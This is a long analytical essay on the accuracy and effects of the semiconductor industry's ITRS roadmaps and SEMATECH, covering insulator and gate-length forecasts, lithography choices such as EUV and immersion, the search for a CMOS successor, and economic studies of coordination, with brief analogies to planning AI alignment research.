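| 2000 update | about 2007 | 2006 or later |
| 2001 | early 2006 | about 2012 |

Between 1997 and 2001, roadmap revisions delayed the forecast date for materials with a dielectric constant (k) of 2.5 by six years, and for those with a k of 2.0 by nine. Both were therefore forecast to be more years away in 2001 than in 1997.

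An insulator with a k below about 2.5 must be full of tiny pores, which make it fragile. It must still survive polishing, cleaning and packaging, and cleaning can damage the pores. It also needs protective layers with a higher k. Monnig calculated that a material with a k of 2.2 would give the finished insulation an effective k of 2.57. The low-k forecast therefore depended on progress in several other processes as well as on finding the right material.

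In 2003 the dates slipped by about three more years, according to STRJ. The 2002 tables listed an effective k of 2.6 to 3.1 for 2004, and the revised tables moved a similar range to 2007. A year later the values stayed the same for the first time in ten years. STRJ attributes this partly to a change of method in 2003, when the working group began to calculate k from a model of the complete insulation, using materials that engineers could realistically develop. One stable year is limited evidence that the new method worked, but it suggests that the earlier values were based more on what chip designers wanted than on what chemists could make.

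Semiconductor Digest's page on the 2013 edition includes much harsher criticism, apparently from a reader who had worked on these materials. The writer calls fifteen years of low-k projections "completely unrealistic" and thinks companies and universities probably wasted more than a billion dollars on them, but doesn't explain that figure. Monnig's table supports the complaint about the dates, but we can't tell from it how much of the research was wasted.

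### Gate lengths after 2001

Early roadmap committees were too cautious about gate length. In 1999 they expected 65-nanometre gates in 2005, but the 2001 edition listed them as already in production. Definitions may explain part of the difference, because the 2001 edition distinguishes the gate as printed (90 nanometres) from the narrower gate left after etching (65 nanometres).

The forecasts then became too optimistic. *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005) reported that in July 2005 Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, a member of the ITRS committee, called the next edition's proposals "significantly more aggressive" on several measures of scaling. Gropp compared the gate lengths in the 2005, 2008, 2011 and 2013 editions and found that the projections shifted by three years, then by five. The 2003 edition had expected a gate length of 18 nanometres in 2010, while Gropp uses 18.4 nanometres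 for 2014 in an exercise.

The committee's forecasts of gate size were wrong in both directions. When gates were shrinking quickly, it assumed the faster rate would continue, and it was slow to notice when the rate changed again.

### Forecasts or targets

There is good reason to read these numbers as targets, in which case missing them was not a forecasting error. Allan and colleagues wrote that the committee put the roadmap together "in the spirit of a challenge", by asking what the industry would need in order to keep following Moore's law. The tables also marked many of the later values as having no known solution.

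But the committee also presented the numbers as forecasts. According to the foreword of the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001), the document "predicts the main trends" over fifteen years. Readers outside the industry accepted the forecasts. For example, the source note for a chart called *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic Plot* lists the roadmap's figures for 2001 to 2016 as data, alongside historical measurements from 1976 to 1999.

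Nickel asked people in the industry whether the 2007 revisions showed a failure to predict the slowdown or merely the end of some ambitious targets. Only Robert Dennard, the lead author of the 1974 paper on scaling, answered. He declined to judge between "wishful thinking" and "hard facts", and added, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

This is a reasonable defence of optimism about shrinking transistors. Khan describes a long history of engineers announcing limits that the industry then overcame, so a committee that discounted such warnings would usually have been right. It is a weaker defence of the clock speed forecasts, because clock speeds stopped rising even though transistors kept shrinking. The committee could have expected Moore's law to continue and still forecast lower clock speeds.

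Roadmap numbers can also be criticized as targets. A target should be worth aiming for, and the committee's own power analysis showed that processors could not run at the clock speeds in its tables without large power savings from unidentified sources. The low-k dates are harder to judge because overambitious dates may have led companies to start work earlier. Whether that benefit outweighed the wasted effort depends on what those companies would have done without the roadmap, which the tables cannot show.

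### Two problems of measurement

Some of the errors happened because people read the forecasts. Chipmakers tried to beat the published dates, and the ITRS committee accepted that its roadmap was partly self-fulfilling. Suppose a company saw a forecast of 130-nanometre chips in 2004 and aimed for 2001 to get ahead of its rivals. The forecast would then be wrong partly because it was influential, and the three-year error would be weak evidence of how well the committee understood the technology. Such competition helps only where engineers can speed up by working harder or spending more. It could bring forward a smaller feature size, but it did not produce a porous insulator on time.

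The names of chip generations also make forecasts harder to check, because one name covers several measurements. In STRJ's tables for 2004, the year of the 90-nanometre node, memory chips had a half-pitch of 90 nanometres, while processors had a half-pitch of 107 nanometres and gates 37 nanometres long. People could disagree about whether the industry was on schedule because they used different measurements.

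Over longer periods, the choice between node names and measured sizes can reverse the result. The 2005 edition's lithography chart put 16-nanometre features in 2019. Khan wrote in 2017 that the industry was already making chips at the "14/16nm" node, which by name was at least two years early. But Frazzoli reported that even the "5-nanometre" chips of 2020 belonged to an 18-nanometre generation when measured properly. On a three-year cycle, the industry would then reach 16 nanometres in 2021, about two years late. This comparison is rough, because the two sources may not have measured the same kind of line, but the industry's progress was clearly much closer to the 2005 forecast than the names suggest.

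Even a physical dimension needs a precise definition. In Solid State Technology's report, the chair of the wiring group said that chipmakers seemed to be packing wires more tightly than the roadmap projected. The chair suspected that some of the difference came from measuring wire spacing without the contacts that connect wires to other layers, which the roadmap's figures included.

### What the roadmaps forecast well

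The roadmaps were most accurate about the half-pitch of memory chips. The 1994 committee's forecasts extended to 2010 and were off by only three to four years, and the 2005 forecast for 2019 may have been even closer. Half-pitch had shrunk steadily for a long time, and engineers could reduce it in many small steps. Forecasts one generation ahead were also usually reliable, even for clock frequency.

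The committee's worst forecasts were for quantities that depended on a limit shared by the whole chip. Clock frequency and processor area ran into limits on heat and cost that extrapolating past trends did not reveal. These errors grew every year, whereas a feature size that arrives three years late stays three years late if progress continues at the planned rate.

Forecasts for new materials fall between the two. The committee correctly predicted that chips would need better insulators, but the industry consistently developed them later than forecast. Many alignment subproblems are more like the insulators than half-pitch, because researchers have to find a method that does not yet exist and have no long series of past results to extrapolate. An alignment roadmap that gave dates for such methods would probably be least accurate about the items funders most wanted to schedule.

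## Two uncertain bets: lithography and the successor to silicon transistors

The chip industry twice had to plan around a technology that nobody yet knew how to build. It needed a way to print lines much finer than the wavelength of ordinary light, and a device to replace the silicon transistor once shrinking stopped helping. Engineers solved the first problem more than ten years later than they had hoped, and they still have not solved the second.

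### How light prints a chip

Each mask in a lithography machine carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and a lens usually shrinks the image to a quarter of its size before it reaches the resist. The light changes the resist chemically, so a developer fluid can wash part of it away and leave the pattern behind.

Light spreads out when it passes through fine openings, which blurs the image if the lines are much narrower than the wavelength. Neisser and Wurm (2012), in *ITRS lithography roadmap*, give the limit for a single exposure as

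smallest half-pitch = 0.25 × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The NA cannot exceed the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the wafer, which is 1 for air. Real factories can approach this limit but not reach it.

Engineers can therefore print finer lines by using a shorter wavelength or a larger aperture. For decades they did both, shortening the wavelength from 435 nanometres to 365 (the I-line), then to 248 and 193. Changing the wavelength is expensive because it usually requires a new light source and resist, and sometimes new lens materials.

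### X-rays

X-rays, with a wavelength of about 1 nanometre, looked like a way to escape the limit. When SEMATECH's planners considered them in 1987, the goal was to print features of 0.35 micrometres, slightly less than the wavelength of the I-line. Khan reports that many people in the industry believed optical lithography was near its fundamental limits and that Japanese companies were ahead in X-ray methods. In the early 1990s a federal advisory committee urged the government to help commercialise X-ray technology from the national laboratories. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded X-ray and optical methods at the same time.

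The I-line turned out to be good enough for 0.35 micrometres. According to Spencer and Seidel, the planners had wanted that generation ready by 1993 and had called for quick decisions because new exposure machines take a long time to develop. The industry was probably able to wait until 1994 because the I-line needed less new equipment than X-rays would have.

X-rays stayed on the roadmap for years afterwards. The ITRS committee's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Lithography* (2001) still listed the energy an X-ray resist would need, 50 to 100 millijoules per square centimetre, compared with 10 to 40 for 193-nanometre resists. Resists that need more energy take longer to expose. Two years later, the same table no longer included X-rays.

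### 157-nanometre light and immersion

By 2001, 157 nanometres seemed to be the next wavelength after 193. NISTEP (2001), a Japanese science-policy institute, published a schedule in which 157-nanometre machines would arrive from 2003, a method that projects electrons from 2006, and extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) from 2008.

The 157-nanometre machines needed lenses made of calcium fluoride. NISTEP expected each machine to use dozens of these lenses, up to 30 centimetres across and 20 centimetres thick. It reported that American developers already thought crystals this large were too difficult to produce commercially. The 2001 ITRS listed the yield, cost and quality of calcium fluoride among the five most difficult challenges in lithography up to 2007.

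In May 2003 Intel announced that it would skip 157-nanometre light and keep using 193-nanometre light for its next generation. Berniker (2003), in *Intel Skipping Over Lithography Tool Generation*, reported that ASML, Nikon and other companies had invested billions in the 157-nanometre technology. Few people in the industry were prepared for the decision, according to Opto & Laser Europe (2003). Suppliers could learn from the roadmap what the industry as a whole was considering, but the roadmap could not commit the largest customer to buying the technology.

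The replacement was immersion lithography, which puts water between the lens and the wafer. Water has a refractive index of 1.44 for 193-nanometre light, which shortens its effective wavelength to about 134 nanometres. With a perfect lens, 157-nanometre light in air could print a half-pitch no smaller than about 39 nanometres, while 193-nanometre light in water could reach about 34. Neisser and Wurm explain that immersion improved resolution by more than switching to 157-nanometre light would have, without new lens materials or fundamentally different resists. Engineers also tried to combine immersion with 157-nanometre light, but gave up because suitable fluids were very hard to find.

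Earlier estimates of the limits had not allowed for immersion. In a conference talk reported by Semiconductor Digest, a speaker named Buss put the limit at 70 nanometres for 193-nanometre light and 50 nanometres for 157-nanometre light. By the formula above, 70 nanometres corresponds to an NA of about 0.7. The calculation was sound for such lenses, but immersion later raised the NA well above 1.

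The 2001 roadmap's summary of ways to extend optical lithography omitted immersion. Its successor, *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition Lithography* (2003), listed immersion as a candidate for the 45-nanometre generation, along with 157-nanometre light, EUV and three electron-beam methods. In both 1987 and 2001, planners had thought carefully about new technologies but too little about what the existing one could still do.

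### Extreme ultraviolet light

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of 193 nanometres. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Neisser (2017), in *Patterning roadmap*, says that each mirror reflects about 65 percent of the light and that there are at least ten of them. At most about 1.3 percent of the light (0.65¹⁰) reaches the wafer, so the source has to be extremely bright. Building a source bright enough took much longer than engineers expected.

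A consortium that included Intel, Motorola, AMD and IBM, working with American national laboratories, built the first EUV machine for printing chips. They unveiled it in April 2001, according to *Trends in Research and Development of Lithography Technology for Next-generation LSIs* (Ogasawara, 2002). Successive editions of the ITRS then moved EUV to later generations of chips. The table includes dates from *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2.0 2015 Edition Lithography* (2015) and from a 2014 update reproduced in *ITRS lithography roadmap* (Neisser and Wurm, 2015).

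| ITRS edition | Expected use of EUV | Start of production |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45 nm, unless electron projection won | 2010 |
| 2003 | 32 nm, and a candidate for 45 nm | 2013 |
| 2009 | A candidate for 22 nm | about 2016 |
| 2011 | A candidate for 22 nm | about 2015 |
| 2014 update | "10 nm" or "7 nm" processors | 2017 or 2018 |
| 2015 | "7 nm" processors | 2018 |

People in the industry were more optimistic, but for most of a decade their forecasts kept putting EUV six or seven years away. Nanowerk's *The long and tortuous path of EUV lithography to full production* (2014) reports that in the late 1990s they expected it in about 2005 or 2006. In 2003 Trybula of SEMATECH predicted 2009. A SemiWiki post on a talk by the software executive Wally Rhines lists later predictions of 2011, made in 2005, and 2013, made in 2006.

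Intel's plans also changed quickly. In February 2003 the company intended to begin pilot production with EUV at 45 nanometres in 2007 or 2008 (Halfhill, 2003). By October it wanted EUV for the 32-nanometre generation in 2009 (Hatcher, 2003).

EUV was delayed partly because chipmakers could manage without it. IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography shootout leaves one technology standing* gave 2009 as the date for EUV but said it might not appear until 2012 if the industry adopted immersion. Both dates were based on the same knowledge of EUV and differed only in how soon anyone would need it. A roadmap that gives each technology a single date cannot show this dependency.

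The main obstacle was still technical. In 2015 EUV machines were only just productive enough for pilot lines, and Neisser thought in 2017 that factories could start using them in 2018 at the earliest. EUV eventually went into volume production, more than a decade after the dates people had given in the late 1990s.

X-ray lithography might have looked as promising as EUV if the industry had needed it as badly. The SemiWiki post quotes the engineer Lars Liebmann as saying that EUV was less advanced than X-ray lithography had been when engineers abandoned it. Liebmann meant this as a criticism of EUV, but EUV later succeeded, which suggests that a technology's maturity is a poor guide to whether it will work. X-rays had to compete with optical methods that could still improve cheaply, whereas by 2012 there was no obvious wavelength to try between 193 nanometres and EUV.

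### Decision dates that passed without a decision

Neisser and Wurm, who both worked at SEMATECH, compared the 2009 and 2011 lithography charts to see whether the lists of candidates were getting shorter as the decision dates approached. For memory chips and processors, they hardly were:

| Half-pitch | Decision due | Candidates in 2009 | Candidates in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 nm | End of 2012 | EUV, multiple patterning, maskless, imprint | The same four |
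| 16 nm | End of 2015 | The same four, self-assembly, interference | The same four, self-assembly |

Multiple patterning prints one layer in several steps, which puts lines closer together than a single exposure allows. Maskless machines draw the pattern with electron beams, and imprint machines stamp it into a liquid. Self-assembly uses polymers that separate into regular stripes, and interference lithography crosses beams of light.

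Earlier editions of the roadmap had done better at narrowing the options. Semiconductor Digest's *Will new technical solutions help lithographers in the future* (2004) found that the 2003 edition left fewer options for the next few generations while adding new ones for later generations. By 2011 the lists for the next generations had stopped shrinking, except for flash memory, where the industry had chosen double patterning. Neisser and Wurm attributed the stall to the resolution limit of optical lithography rather than to slow progress on the alternatives.

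Leaving the choice open cost money because each candidate needed its own machines and materials, and most needed their own masks or resists. The 2003 ITRS listed "resources for developing multiple technologies at the same time" among the industry's difficulties. Nanowerk's article estimates that companies and governments had spent $15 billion to $20 billion on EUV alone by 2014. Its author, who ran a company specialising in imprint technology, a competitor to EUV, doesn't explain the estimate.

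But choosing early would probably have been worse. EUV was the leading candidate in 2012, and Neisser and Wurm thought it could be in production by 2014. If chipmakers had relied on it for the 22-nanometre generation, they would have had no machines productive enough to make the chips. They used double patterning instead, then extended multiple patterning to the "14-nanometre" and "10-nanometre" generations. If they had dropped EUV, they would have faced ever more exposures per layer, higher costs and more complicated designs.

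The generation's name also made the decision look more urgent than it was. According to the 2015 ITRS, the most closely spaced metal lines in one published design for a "22-nanometre" processor had a half-pitch of 40 nanometres. A single immersion exposure could still print these lines, although other parts of the chip needed double patterning.

Looking for a single winning method may also have been a mistake. Neisser wrote in 2017 that different chips might use different methods, with imprint for some flash memory and EUV for processors. Each method would then have a smaller market than its developers had hoped.

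Keeping several candidates was therefore prudent, given what engineers knew in 2012. But the charts made the industry look better hedged than it was, because they showed the candidates without the amount invested in each. EUV had by far the most investment. Maskless lithography was on both charts, but in 2015 its developers still had no machine that could pattern whole wafers.

The decision dates were less useful than a statement of what each method had to achieve, because a funder can check such a condition every year, while a date arrives whether or not the technology is ready. Neisser and Wurm gave such a statement for EUV in 2015. To be cheaper than multiple patterning for "7-nanometre" processors, a machine had to process about 75 wafers an hour. This required about 125 watts of light and a resist that needed only 20 millijoules per square centimetre. The latest reported power was 80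 watts, and good resists needed about 40 millijoules, so throughput had to improve three- or fourfold.

### 450-millimetre wafers

The move to larger wafers was a different kind of problem because engineers knew roughly what they had to build. A 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one. The lithography tables scheduled the larger size for 2013 in the 2001 edition and for 2012 in the 2003 edition.

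The industry had made a similar change before. In 1997 American and Japanese companies worked together on standards for 300-millimetre wafers, and factories adopted them. Chipmakers formed the Global 450 Consortium under SEMATECH for 450-millimetre wafers. Khan reports that it stalled after Intel and Samsung pulled out.

One weakness of the plan was that larger wafers save less in lithography than in steps that treat the whole wafer at once. The 2001 ITRS had warned that lithography might take a larger share of total cost after the move to 300 millimetres. By the 2010s there were also far fewer companies to buy the new equipment.

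The larger wafer could fail even without a rival technology, because factories could keep using the old size. The roadmap gave everyone the same date, but the plan depended on a few companies that were free to leave. A dependency map would have been more useful here if it had shown which companies the others needed.

### Early warnings about the silicon transistor

Buss also warned in the same talk that the limits of CMOS would disrupt progress even if engineers could print 20-nanometre lines.

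The 1994 roadmap had already raised the problem that leakage would prevent engineers from reducing the voltage forever. Khan found this in a section called "Needs Not Addressed", which encouraged research into "novel devices" and warned that the industry was not doing enough to understand the practical limits of scaling. The 1997 edition barely mentioned the subject.

The first attempts to fund such research went badly. In spring 1999, the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), through which chipmakers pay for university research, asked a Cornell University centre to look for a replacement for CMOS. The researchers had spent the first half of that reporting year on 20-nanometre CMOS. In September they proposed combining CMOS with transistors that switch single electrons. The SRC rejected the proposal because it was not ambitious enough and lacked the characteristics a replacement would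 need.

### Candidates that came and went

When the ITRS committee first surveyed "emerging research devices" in 2001, it expected that CMOS scaling, as engineers then knew it, would end by 2016. But it thought few of the new devices could compete directly with CMOS and most would complement it.

The next edition was more pessimistic. Four researchers, three from the SRC and one from Intel, analysed the physics of any switch that works by moving electrons. They concluded that even a new device of this kind might not be much smaller or faster than the best possible CMOS, mainly because engineers could not remove heat quickly enough from densely packed switches. The 2003 chapter found none of the existing candidates viable and called for research into other physical mechanisms.

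Khan tabulated which candidates each edition included, from 2001 to 2013. Seven of the 22 are below.

| Candidate | How it would work | Editions |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum cellular automata | Neighbouring cells influence one another's state | 2001, 2003 |
| Resonant tunnelling | Electrons cross barriers only at certain energies | 2001–2005 |
| Single-electron transistor | One electron passes at a time | 2001–2009 |
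| Molecular electronics | Molecules act as switches | 2001, 2003, 2007, 2009 |
| Spin transistor | Uses the magnetic orientation of electrons | 2003–2013 |
| Tunnel transistor | Electrons tunnel through a barrier, which needs less voltage | 2009–2013 |
| All-spin logic | Magnets store bits and exchange them by spin | 2011–2013 |

The 2011 and 2013 editions listed none of the five candidates from 2001. Of the 13 candidates they did list, only the spin transistor had appeared before 2009. The committee may have been good at dropping ideas that didn't work, but this turnover also means that few candidates stayed on the list long enough for anyone to see steady progress.

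The list was also not an independent judgement of the research. Khan found that several company researchers who helped supervise the industry's main programme on new devices also contributed to the chapter. This programme was already funding many of the candidates that were later added to the list.

### The Nanoelectronics Research Initiative

The programme was the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative (NRI), which six American chipmakers founded in 2005 to demonstrate a device that could replace the CMOS transistor as a switch by 2020.

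The NRI was much smaller than one plan the industry had considered. In January 2004 Paolo Gargini, the ITRS chair, proposed an institute with a budget of about $600 million a year, mostly from the government. The board of the Semiconductor Industry Association instead approved the NRI, which received about $20 million a year from companies, states and federal agencies. SEMATECH, by comparison, had spent about $200 million a year from 1987 to 1997.

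The founders based their research priorities on physics rather than on a list of favoured devices. Because the 2003 analysis had found a limit for switches that move electric charge, their first priority was to represent information by something other than charge, such as magnetism. Their other priorities included new ways to move data and heat. They also looked for gaps in the research that the US National Science Foundation was already funding.

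By 2008 the NRI had four university centres, each working on several devices. It also shared the cost of more varied projects with the National Science Foundation, which paid 90 percent. Companies sent some of their researchers to work at the centres. One participant from Intel spent five years with the centre at UCLA and said the job was mainly getting people to collaborate.

At first each centre estimated the performance of its own devices, and people from the companies found these estimates unreliable. In 2009 the NRI introduced a common benchmark. Researchers had to explain how their device would perform a standard function, such as adding two numbers, and estimate the time, energy and chip area this would take. The organisers could then plot every device against CMOS on the same chart.

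The benchmark had two weaknesses. Few of the devices existed as working prototypes, so many of the numbers were calculated rather than measured. The test circuits were also ones that suit CMOS, which could hide the value of a device that does something new, such as keeping its state when the power is off.

Even so, the results changed the research. Some academics had feared that the companies would use the benchmark to end their projects, but they later said it helped them understand the industry's problem and redesign their devices. A 2015 update found that the connections between the new devices accounted for most of their delay and energy use. A better switch would therefore help little without better wiring, which nobody had established when the programme began.

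The NRI also narrowed its options, something the lithographers had found difficult to do. In 2011 it asked the centres to concentrate on fewer devices. The centre in Albany, New York, went from four devices to two and from 21 lead researchers to 14. In 2013 the NRI reduced the number of centres to three and changed its goal from a general replacement for CMOS by 2020 to technologies that could outperform CMOS "on critical applications" in ten years or more.

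Khan wrote in 2017 that neither the industry nor its government and academic partners had found a successor to silicon transistors. The original deadline has since passed, and almost all chips still use CMOS.

### Why no successor emerged

One explanation is that the roadmap concentrated people and money on CMOS, leaving too little for the alternatives. The NRI's early experience supports this. Jeff Welser, its founding director, told Khan that professors kept proposing new versions of the ordinary field-effect transistor even after the NRI had asked for something else. They were used to companies rejecting anything that would not help within a few chip generations, and they did not believe the industry's priorities had changed.

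The industry also wanted any new device to be compatible with CMOS. This requirement would make a new device easier to adopt, but it ruled out designs that needed a completely different chip. The NRI's members were chipmakers, so it lacked the design companies, equipment suppliers and computer makers who could have helped rethink the whole system.

The other explanation is that nothing better was physically possible. People tried to replace silicon chips long before the first roadmap. Westinghouse promised a breakthrough in molecular electronics around 1960, and IBM worked on superconducting computers in the 1970s, but neither produced a replacement. In the 1990s DARPA funded work on resonant tunnelling and single-electron devices outside the industry's roadmap, aiming for systems 10 to 100 times faster. A European programme funded similar work from 1996. Khan found no sign that any other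 country's public research was ahead of that of the United States.

Any successor also had to compete with CMOS as it improved. Chipmakers kept improving CMOS with new materials and transistor shapes, much as lithographers had kept extending the use of 193-nanometre light. Chip designers found other ways to improve performance. Google reported that its specialised machine-learning chip was 100 times better on some measures than ordinary chips, despite using an older manufacturing process. Gains like these made a successor to the silicon transistor less urgent.

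The physical explanation fits more of the evidence, because the alternatives failed before the roadmap existed and in programmes outside it. It isn't conclusive, since the argument about heat applies only to devices that move charge, and researchers built too few prototypes of other kinds of device to rule them out. The roadmap's clearest failing was delay. The industry recorded the need for a successor in 1994 but didn't set up an organised search until 2005. Nobody knows whether an earlier search would have found one.

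### How far the two cases generalise

Two histories from one industry can disprove some general claims. The lithography lists stayed open past their decision dates, so a shared roadmap does not always force people to settle on one technology too early. The 1994 warning shows that recording a neglected problem does not ensure that anyone will fund it.

These cases cannot show how often roadmaps help or harm research. They are well known partly because the problems were so difficult, and there is no second chip industry, one without a roadmap, to compare them with. If companies had planned separately, EUV might have arrived earlier, or investors might have abandoned it.

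Chipmakers could wait for EUV lithography because multiple patterning still worked, and they could keep improving CMOS while they looked for a successor. If today's methods for overseeing AI systems stop working as the systems become more capable, alignment researchers may have no older method to extend. Leaving the choice open would then be much riskier than it was for the chip industry, and funders would need to know early which methods were about to fail.

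## What the roadmap changed, and why it ended

Chips improved at roughly the pace of Moore's law for decades before the first shared roadmap, and they kept improving after the last ITRS, so the roadmap was not the only cause of progress. It is harder to tell whether the roadmap sped progress up. Economists have looked for evidence by comparing companies inside and outside SEMATECH, and chip prices before and after the industry moved to a faster cycle.

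### How people used the roadmap

The roadmap had no authority over anyone, so it mattered only if people used it to make their own decisions, as SEMATECH's managers did. George Scalise of the Semiconductor Industry Association attended the first roadmap meeting in 1991 with Gordon Moore. In the National Academies' *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, Scalise recalled that they met partly because SEMATECH needed to rethink its role and had no roadmap to guide it.

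SEMATECH was then shifting from experiments in its own factory to paying equipment makers to develop better machines. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that its spending on such projects rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half its budget. To spend this money well, SEMATECH had to know which machines the industry would need and when.

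The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) reorganised its university research around the chapters of the 1994 roadmap, and academics began to cite the roadmap in grant proposals. These citations are weak evidence of influence, since applicants may have described the same research in new terms.

The evidence from suppliers is better, because some of them lost money by relying on the roadmap's dates. Equipment makers used the roadmap to time their move from 200- to 300-millimetre wafers, and they paid for a new generation of machines before chipmakers were ready to buy it. The economist David Mowery told the National Academies symposium that companies that took the timeline literally had faced higher costs, but that this was not the roadmap's fault, since no roadmap can eliminate uncertainty. Scalise attributed the delay partly to the industry's business cycle.

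Kenneth Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas, told the same symposium that the industry used the roadmap to find "showstoppers", the missing pieces that could hold up a whole generation of chips, and to get people working on them. He knew of no other competitive industry whose members collaborated only on investment in technology. A 1984 law made such collaboration easier by partly exempting registered research consortia from antitrust rules.

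### Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy

Khan notes that several scholars see Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy that came true because the industry worked to keep up with it. One of them is Robert Schaller, whose 2004 dissertation is a case study of the ITRS.

Flamm (2004), in *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, explains how this could have worked before there was a formal plan. Each chipmaker expected its rivals to release new products on Moore's schedule, so it had to do the same to stay competitive. It might otherwise have preferred a different schedule.

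More than ten years before the first roadmap, memory companies that fell behind schedule could lose the market to competitors. Around 1980, most American companies tried to introduce new manufacturing methods with their 64-kilobit chips, ran into problems and finished late. Japanese companies improved their existing designs instead, reached the market almost two years earlier and soon dominated it.

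The theory that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy is hard to test because the law's doubling time varied between one and two years, so a wide range of outcomes would have seemed to confirm it. Expectations also had limited power, since clock speeds levelled off even though the ITRS committee had expected them to keep rising too.

### The move to a two-year cycle

In the mid-1990s new generations of chips began to arrive every two years instead of every three. Flamm sees this as deliberate, since SEMATECH had adopted a long-range plan in 1992 to shorten the time between generations. William Spencer, who led SEMATECH, gave a similar account in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002). The MicroTech 2000 planners had wanted to skip a generation to reach one-gigabit memory chips by 2000. The industry disliked that idea and reached the goal by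 speeding up the generations instead.

But the roadmap changed its schedule only after the industry had sped up. The 1994 edition still planned for three years between generations, and the 250-nanometre generation arrived a year early. The roadmap did not schedule a two-year interval until 1997. The 1999 edition called for a return to a slower cycle, but chipmakers ignored it and introduced the 130-nanometre generation in 2001. If coordination had set the pace, they would probably have slowed down when the roadmap did.

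Robert Doering of Texas Instruments told the National Academies symposium that the two-year cycle resulted purely from competition. Doering added that the roadmap might have encouraged it by putting "a stake in the ground" that companies could try to pass. Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers were also putting more pressure on American ones at the time.

Flamm thinks it may be impossible to separate the effects of coordination from those of the announcement. Once a large group of chipmakers had published earlier dates, suppliers had good reason to expect a faster cycle, and their preparations could have made it happen.

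Flamm's analysis of prices does show roughly how much the faster cycle could have achieved. The cost of each component on a chip is

cost per component = (cost per area of silicon × area of the chip) / number of components

Flamm assumes a constant cost per area and four times as many components per chip in each generation. Finer lines halve the area of each component, so the chip doubles in area and the cost per component halves. In practice, better designs kept each new chip to about 1.4 times the area of the last. The table shows how fast the cost per component would then fall each year.

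| Source of improvement | Three-year cycle | Two-year cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Finer lines only | 21% | 29% |
| Finer lines and better designs | 30% | 41% |

The 30 percent figure matches the actual fall in the prices of memory chips and microprocessors from 1974 to 1995, although Flamm had used memory chips to estimate the contribution of better designs. *Measuring Moore's Law* likewise finds that the cost of manufacturing a transistor fell by an average of 20 to 30 percent a year while the progression continued.

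In the late 1990s, however, prices fell by more than 60 percent a year. The shorter cycle can account for the annual rate of decline rising from 30 to 41 percent, or about a third of the acceleration. Flamm attributes much of the rest to temporary causes, such as swings in demand and stronger competition. Even if the roadmap alone caused the two-year cycle, it would explain only a minor part of the sudden fall in prices.

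### SEMATECH and research spending

Irwin and Klenow studied SEMATECH, the consortium where much of the American roadmap work took place, rather than the roadmap itself. They considered two ways it could affect its members' research budgets. Members might spend more if they used the consortium to commit themselves to research that benefits the whole industry, which each would otherwise leave to others. Or they might spend less because sharing results let them avoid repeating one another's work.

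Irwin and Klenow used annual data on 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, six of them SEMATECH members. They adjusted for each company's usual research spending, its spending in the previous year, its age and any changes that affected the whole industry. After these adjustments, members spent less on research than expected, by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. Irwin and Klenow estimated that this saved the members about $300 million a year and reduced the industry's total research spending by 9 percent.

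They concluded that members were mainly sharing research, which would be good news because companies would be getting the same knowledge for less money. Members' profits also rose by 5 to 7 percent of sales relative to other companies'. But that is several times the estimated savings on research, so members probably had other advantages too. The estimates for investment and productivity were too imprecise to be useful.

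Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found serious problems with this study. Only 11 of its 71 companies made a broad range of chips, and these included all six SEMATECH members. Another 12 were not directly involved in making chips. The published article also swapped two sets of results, and one estimate, reported as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, should have been about 0.01.

Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but the results were still unstable. For companies with a broad range of chips, they estimated that SEMATECH membership raised research spending by 1.2 percent of sales when they weighted every company equally, but lowered it by 2.3 percent when they gave more weight to companies with more assets. They concluded that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

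They also argued that such a reduction would not prove that members were sharing research, and that sharing does not always reduce spending. For example, two companies might each need the same three preliminary projects before they could start a project of their own. If they split the cost of the preliminary work, both might find their own projects worthwhile and do more research than before.

The members' own behaviour is better evidence that SEMATECH was useful to them, because they contributed more after federal funding ended in 1996 than they had before. According to Flamm and Wang, a 1996 dissertation by John Horrigan found that SEMATECH's technical announcements raised the share prices of members that both made and used chips, such as IBM. The announcements had little effect on specialist chipmakers such as Intel, but some non-members seemed to benefit.

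None of these studies measured the effect of the roadmap itself. Companies could have saved money by testing equipment together without a fifteen-year plan.

### The recovery of the American chip industry

People often give SEMATECH some of the credit for the American industry's recovery from Japanese competition. The roadmap can't have started this recovery, because profits began to improve in 1988, four years before the first edition. SEMATECH itself had opened only in 1987, and Irwin and Klenow point out that new research would have taken longer than that to raise profits. Sharing existing research could have helped immediately, but not by enough to explain the recovery.

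They give three other explanations. The dollar had fallen sharply, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A trade agreement with Japan had weakened foreign competition. The market was shifting from memory chips, which Japanese companies dominated, to microprocessors, where American companies were stronger. Intel had left the main memory market in 1985 to concentrate on processors, and the boom in personal computers then created enormous demand for them.

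These changes could explain most of the recovery without SEMATECH or the roadmap. The roadmap may have helped American companies keep their lead in the 1990s, but there is no good estimate of how much.

### What Intel gained

Intel had particular reasons to want a fast, shared schedule. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* argues that Moore used Moore's law to sell chips and outcompete other companies as well as to guide engineers. It also argues that Intel's "deft management of the roadmaps" helped it stay dominant until the mid-2010s. A fast schedule suits a company that can afford new factories for every generation, because its suppliers have the machines ready and its smaller rivals struggle to keep up.

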